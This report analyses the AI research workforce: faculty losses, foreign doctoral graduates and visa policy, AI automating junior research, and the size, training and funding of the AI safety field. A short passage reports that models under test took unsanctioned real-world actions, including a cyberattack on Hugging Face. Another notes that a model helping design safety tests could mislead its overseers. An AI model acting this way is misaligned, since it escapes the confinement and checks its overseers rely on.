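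The median computing department awards about 0.45 doctorates a year for each tenure-track professor, so if a professor leaves and the post stays empty for ten years, the department will train four or five fewer PhDs. Companies then compete for fewer graduates, which pushes up pay and makes it harder for universities to keep their remaining staff. NSF's 2024 finding that hiring teachers was the main obstacle to expanding AI programmes fits this pattern.

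Recent data on faculty are discouraging, although they do not show how much of the loss is due to hiring by companies. In departments with continuous records, the number of assistant professors fell by 6.6% in 2025 and the number of full professors by 5.4%. Nine in ten departments lost at least one faculty member, counting retirements and moves to other universities. Departments expected to hire about 11.5% more assistant professors the following year.

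### Researchers from abroad

Foreign students earn most of the computer science doctorates awarded by North American universities. In 2025 they received 962 (64%) of the 1,499 doctorates for which departments reported residency, and they made up 70% of new doctoral students whose residency was reported. These figures don't count immigrants who already had permanent residence as foreign students, so the foreign-born share is higher.

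Most foreign students who earn computing PhDs at American universities appear to stay in the country, at least at first. Of 1,472 new PhDs whose location was known, 1,368 took their first job in the United States. If 64% of the 1,472 were foreign and everyone who left was foreign, nearly nine in ten foreign graduates would still have stayed. The true rate may be lower, because departments had lost track of 621 others, and people who go abroad are probably harder to trace.

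The United States is gaining fewer AI researchers who move later in their careers. Stanford HAI used data from the company Zeki to compare how many AI authors and inventors moved to the United States with how many left. The net gain, a twelve-month rolling average, fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. Fewer arrivals, more departures or both could explain the fall. The decline began after 2022, so the policies of 2025 may not account for all of it. The data exclude researchers in China, one of the main sources of foreign talent.

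Those policies affect both training and recruitment. The federal government revoked student visas and discouraged foreign enrolment, so Stanford HAI expected fewer foreign graduates in the coming years. The number of foreign doctoral applicants was still rising in 2025, but most would have applied the previous winter, before the changes. In September 2025 President Trump also ordered employers to pay $100,000 with each new petition for an H-1B visa, the main temporary visa for skilled workers, if the worker was outside the country. The order was to last a year unless he extended it. Foreign students who changed to an H-1B without leaving the United States were generally exempt.

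The flat $100,000 fee is small for a company that pays a researcher millions of dollars, but it is more than most universities pay a postdoctoral researcher in a year. It therefore made it harder for universities to bring in researchers from abroad just as they were losing teachers. The White House's August 2026 national security science strategy put building the science and technology workforce first among its means, and also called for stronger protection of research against foreign theft.

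The case for recruiting abroad is that training more Americans takes years, while an experienced immigrant can start at once. Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, made a version of this argument in reply to Teitelbaum, telling Inside Higher Ed that immigration was largely why the shortage of scientists and engineers was not worse. He also argued that pay is a poor test of a shortage, because a company that cannot find staff at home may hire more cheaply in a country such as Estonia instead of raising pay.

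Critics reply that expanding visas hurts American workers. An article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking argues that supporters of expanded visas wanted to spare employers from paying American scientists full market wages, and that visa holders without full rights in the labour market are more compliant workers. Teitelbaum said technology employers were running a very effective lobbying campaign. Francis (2014) reported in *STEM Labor Shortage Pushed by Lobbyists To Get More H-1B Visas* that, in Teitelbaum's view, the campaign's main goal seemed to be more H-1B visas.

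Both sides accept that more immigration tends to slow the growth of pay, but they disagree about whether that is beneficial or harmful. The critics' argument is strongest for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, who do much of the research in universities for modest pay and often depend on their employer for a visa. It is weaker for senior AI researchers, whose pay has risen sharply despite decades of immigration. Closing the border to them would probably move some of the work abroad, because the largest AI companies already have laboratories in several countries.

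### When AI does part of the research

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of their research, which changes what companies need from new hires. Junior researchers have traditionally spent much of their time writing code, running experiments and tidying up results, all of which AI can increasingly do. Senior researchers spend more of their time choosing problems and judging whether results are right, so cheap AI assistance may make them more valuable.

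The evidence so far is indirect. The decline in jobs for the youngest software developers matches this account, but most of them never worked in AI research, and higher interest rates or earlier over-hiring could also have contributed. New PhDs have not seen a similar decline, since the share of them going into industry rose in 2025, but they took those jobs before the large advances of 2026. Separate figures for junior and senior hiring at the leading laboratories would be stronger evidence, but the companies do not publish them.

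If laboratories do hire fewer juniors, they could repeat the universities' problem with faculty. Researchers learn judgement partly by doing routine work under someone experienced. A company that gives this work to AI saves money now, but it may have fewer people to promote in ten years, unless AI can do the senior work by then.

Employers adapted to shortages of researchers long before AI. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, describe how employers rewrite job descriptions, reorganise laboratories and give technicians some of the work of PhD engineers. Forecasters have always struggled with such substitution because it means that a given amount of research doesn't require a fixed number of people, and AI further weakens the relationship between the two.

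Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers. If AI doubles what each one can do, the laboratory needs only 500 for the same work. But if cheaper research leads it to take on three times as many projects, it needs 1,500. The number it needs depends on how much more research it wants at the lower cost, and on whether it has enough computing power to run the extra experiments. A forecaster would have to estimate all of these, and how fast AI improves, to predict even whether the number will rise or fall.

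In its projections for federal agencies, NSF assumed a rate of growth without estimating how much work each person would do. That simplification was reasonable in 2024, but it is a poor basis for deciding how many doctoral students to admit in 2026, because they will not graduate until 2031 or 2032.

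## The growth of the AI safety research workforce

AI safety research is technical work on making AI systems behave as their developers intend and on testing them for danger. In Strategy 4 of NITRD's 2016 *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, the task force called for more investment in this research, citing "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper from the same year. Its proposed research topics included "confinement strategies", or ways to keep a system contained during testing. But in Strategy 7, which covers the workforce, the task force did not discuss who would do this research.

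Confining AI models has since become a practical problem. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unsanctioned actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. In its 2024 report to Congress, NSF listed "expert practitioners of AI oversight and safety" among the people the government probably needed more of, but did not estimate how many.

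### Counting safety researchers

Stephen McAleese published the most detailed public counts, one in 2022 and another in 2025. He listed the organisations he could find worldwide, estimated the staff of each from its website, LinkedIn and its publications, and fitted a curve to the yearly totals since 2010. He counted in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time researchers count as one.

The 2025 list has 68 active organisations doing technical work, with 620 full-time equivalent staff (FTEs). The 45 organisations doing policy, governance or advocacy have 489. Another version of the list has 604 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs. McAleese rounds the figures to 600 and 500.

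| FTEs worldwide | 2022 | 2025 | Yearly growth between the counts | Yearly growth on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% | 21% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 71% | about 30% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% | not given |

At 21% a year, the technical field would double in about 3.6 years, but it doubled in three years between the two counts, which implies growth of 26% a year. The 21% estimate is probably too low because McAleese assumed that each organisation had always employed its present number of people. Google DeepMind, founded in 2010, therefore counts as 30 safety researchers in every year since, which makes the early field look too big. The model gives about 50 researchers for 2015, while someone who was around at the time remembers at most 30.

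The non-technical figures are harder to compare. In 2022 McAleese counted researchers, but the 2025 list includes campaigners at PauseAI and 50 people at the European AI Office, so some of the fivefold rise comes from a wider definition.

His 2022 model had predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, and he counted 28% more. The true number may be higher still, because he counted only people at organisations known for safety work. This leaves out university researchers who work on safety in ordinary computer science departments, and people who split their time between safety and other research on language models. The count also omits many Chinese groups. It lists 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a member of the center put the real figure at about 18.

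McAleese's estimate also overcounts in places. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence is listed with 25 people, but one of its researchers guessed that about a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks of advanced AI. Apart Research appears twice in the technical table, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40, and removing one of the entries would lower the total to 610 or 580. These errors are small compared with the omission of academics. One critic noticed that McAleese's revisions had always raised his figures for past years, and suggested that he was still undercounting by 50% to 100%. Part of that increase came from a change in his method, so the critic's range is rough.

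Safety research may be growing more slowly than AI research as a whole. The number of machine learning papers has roughly doubled every two years, a growth rate of about 41% a year. If the number of researchers has grown nearly as fast, safety researchers are a shrinking share of the field.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for 2026. Growth of 21% to 26% would have brought the technical total to between 750 and 780 by the autumn. The leading companies do not seem to publish the size of their safety teams either. McAleese's 2025 figures were 40 technical researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, though another reader put DeepMind's team at more than 40.

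It is difficult to determine who belongs to an AI company's safety team. According to MATS, a training organisation that interviewed hiring managers in late 2025, AI companies separate research on safety methods from the engineering that builds those methods into products. They fill many of the engineering posts from their existing staff, who may never have worked for a team or organisation with "safety" in its name.

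McAleese estimated that 75 people worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute, 50 of them technical staff, and 10 at its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He did not break down his totals by country, so they do not include a count of safety researchers in the United States.

### How people enter the field

Many newcomers start with a fellowship, which gives them a few months of paid research under an experienced mentor. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) runs one of the largest, mainly in Berkeley and London. It received about 2,200 applications for summer 2026, made about 120 offers and put another 63 people on a waiting list (MATS, 2026). The acceptance rate was about 5%, down from 33% in summer 2022.

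MATS also checked how well its selection process predicted mentors' ratings of the people it admitted. The information in applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort. A coding test predicted admission but not ratings. Some of this weakness is unavoidable because mentors rate only the people MATS admitted, who vary less than the full applicant pool. Even so, MATS is probably turning away many people who would have done as well as those it accepted.

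The terms have improved quickly, especially the allowance for computing power.

| MATS cohort | Stipend | Computing budget |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | $15,000 for 12 weeks | $12,000 for 12 weeks, or about $4,300 a month |
| Autumn 2026 | $5,000 a month | $8,000 a month |
| Winter 2027 | $6,400 a month | up to $16,000 a month for technical work |

MATS also pays for housing, meals and travel. Excluding those expenses, a technical fellow who uses the whole computing budget in winter 2027 will cost about $62,000 over 12 weeks, compared with $27,000 the summer before. Philanthropists provide much of the money. MATS named Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy as essential donors. Coefficient Giving probably supplies well over half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety.

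MATS had trained 446 fellows in four years when it advertised its summer 2026 programme. It said that about 80% of its alumni worked in AI safety or security and about 10% had co-founded organisations, including the testing group Apollo Research. These figures may overstate the programme's success, because MATS warned that the 123 people who answered its 2025 alumni survey were disproportionately engaged and successful. In a separate check of 647 profiles from nine fellowships, the share who stayed in the field was also about 80%, but the compiler had no fixed definition of safety work.

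The same check found about 30 people, or 4.5%, working at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. In a 2024 survey, MATS identified three early alumni who described their work as AI capabilities. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. So a small part of the money given for safety has gone to training people who make AI more powerful.

Companies also run their own fellowships. Anthropic's fellows have studied "subliminal learning", in which one model passes a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. In one experiment, a model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference, provided that both had started from the same base model. Anthropic also recruits through the programme. It reported that over 80% of its first cohort produced papers and over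 40% then joined the company full-time.

University student groups bring people in earlier, and many of their organisers hope to become researchers. The UK's AI Security Institute employs researchers and supplies mentors to MATS. One estimate from spring 2026 was that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish technical fellowships that year. If 80% of them found safety jobs, the new arrivals alone would outnumber everyone in McAleese's 2025 count. Given the hiring evidence, it is more likely that most of these fellows will not find such jobs soon than that the field has grown far faster than his curve. Some people also take more than one fellowship, so the number of individuals is lower than the estimate.

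The traditional alternative to a fellowship is a doctorate, which often has federal support and costs $200,000 or more in stipends alone. A fellowship is much cheaper and can adapt more closely to current research. For autumn 2026, for example, the MATS fellowship added tracks in biosecurity and in founding organisations. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, which would provide 360 places if each had 120 fellows. By comparison, North American universities produced about 440 new AI PhDs in 2024.

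Doctoral students have years to learn to choose problems and recover from bad choices, but fellows in private programs have 12 weeks. Hiring managers told MATS that three months was often too short even to show whether someone could work independently. Relying on these programs also leaves the supply of safety researchers dependent on a few donors and on the companies whose systems those researchers are supposed to check. Federal statisticians can barely track this training because fellows earn no degree.

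### What limits the field

The 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders whom MATS interviewed mostly blamed a lack of senior researchers. Each can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work falls, so even an organisation with money may be unable to take on beginners. It instead hires people who need little supervision, and relies on recommendations from researchers it trusts. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* similarly found that employers most wanted people who could lead work on their own.

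Some of the shortage of experienced people in AI safety may come from the way organisations recruit. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, law and policy, who called entering AI safety the most complicated career move they had made. Most fellowships select for research skills, and employers want familiarity with the field, which outsiders have little chance to acquire. A lawyer or an operations manager cannot supervise an interpretability experiment, but could take over the administrative work that researchers now do.

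Donors give hundreds of millions of dollars a year to AI safety, but only an estimated 30 to 60 people worldwide decide where the money goes. Some of them say they leave good proposals unfunded because they have no time to assess them. More donations would not help the workforce grow much until there are more people to distribute the money.

Some kinds of research depend more than others on computing power and access to models. The monthly computing budget at MATS has nearly quadrupled in three cohorts, which suggests that useful experiments are getting more expensive. Outside researchers cannot buy access to a model that a company has not released, however large their budget. According to MATS, only researchers at the leading companies can study how to build a safety measure into a commercial system without making the system worse at coding or following instructions.

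There is also some doubt about how much a larger workforce would achieve. One rule of thumb, Price's law, holds that half the work in a field comes from the square root of the number of contributors, which would be about 25 people out of 620. McAleese tested a related rule, Lotka's law, on posts to an online forum for alignment research:

number of people who write X posts = C ÷ Xⁿ

Here C is the number of people who write one post, and n was about 2.3. If 80 people write one post each, about 16 write two and six write three. Doubling C doubles each group and therefore the total output. In this model a few people do much of the work, but growth still increases output because a larger field contains more of these people. The model assumes that newcomers are as able as the people already in the field and can find mentors, which the hiring managers doubt. It also counts all posts equally, although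 one good idea may contribute more than a hundred posts.

AI systems could ease or worsen the shortage of people. Managers told MATS that senior engineers get far more from AI tools than juniors do, because they notice when the generated code is badly designed. The managers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. Demand has already begun to change. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, which MATS published in 2024, reported that the large laboratories mainly wanted "iterators", researchers who could work quickly through a backlog of experiments. By late 2025 most technical organisations expected "connectors", who originate new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years.

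These forecasts come from people in the middle of a rapid change, and MATS has not formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up. Automating safety research also raises a problem that automating other research does not, because a model may help design the tests used to decide whether models are safe. Senior researchers, who are already scarce, have to be able to tell when that help is wrong or misleading.

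### Whether to stay at the companies

In autumn 2026 several people left the leading AI companies and said publicly that the industry was moving too fast. Jacob Coxon, who had researched model training at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced his resignation on 7 September. According to Nolan, Coxon thought Anthropic's staff understood the dangers but were "locked in a race to get there first".

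Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI systems. Shortly afterward, in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that competition pushes every company to spend too little on safety. He wanted to show that independent checks were possible, because a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing.

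David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years, during which he had written the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He called for the kind of care taken at nuclear plants. He objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and fixing problems as they appear, which he said "guarantees periodic failures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

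These departures hardly changed the number of safety researchers. Coxon had worked on building models, Benton moved from one safety job to another, and Robinson reported on safety rather than running experiments. The departures matter more as testimony, particularly because senior people who stayed agreed with much of it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said publicly that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". In July more than 1,300 employees of the leading companies had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

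In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create deep learning, asked safety-minded staff to quit. He wrote that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the argument that each company must build more advanced AI first because its rivals would behave worse. Bengio has an interest in the outcome, since he was also recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero, so at least one employer outside the companies can afford to hire people who leave.

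Bengio conceded that staff inside AI companies have "vastly more information and resources" than the public. They can examine a model before its release and may be able to delay that release. Benton described former colleagues who feared that less conscientious people would replace them if they left. The argument for staying is strongest for someone whose work depends on unreleased models and whose managers act on their warnings. It is weak for a researcher whose findings never change a launch. That researcher may do more good at an outside organisation, training junior researchers whom nobody there has time to supervise.

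A large exodus of researchers from AI companies would hamper outside evaluators such as METR in a way that a few resignations would not. These evaluators depend on the companies for access to their newest systems, and on people inside who understand what the evaluators find. Benton therefore wants the public to demand independent assessments of each company's safety standards and more disclosure of incidents and of progress towards self-improving AI. With such rules in place, a researcher would give up less by leaving.
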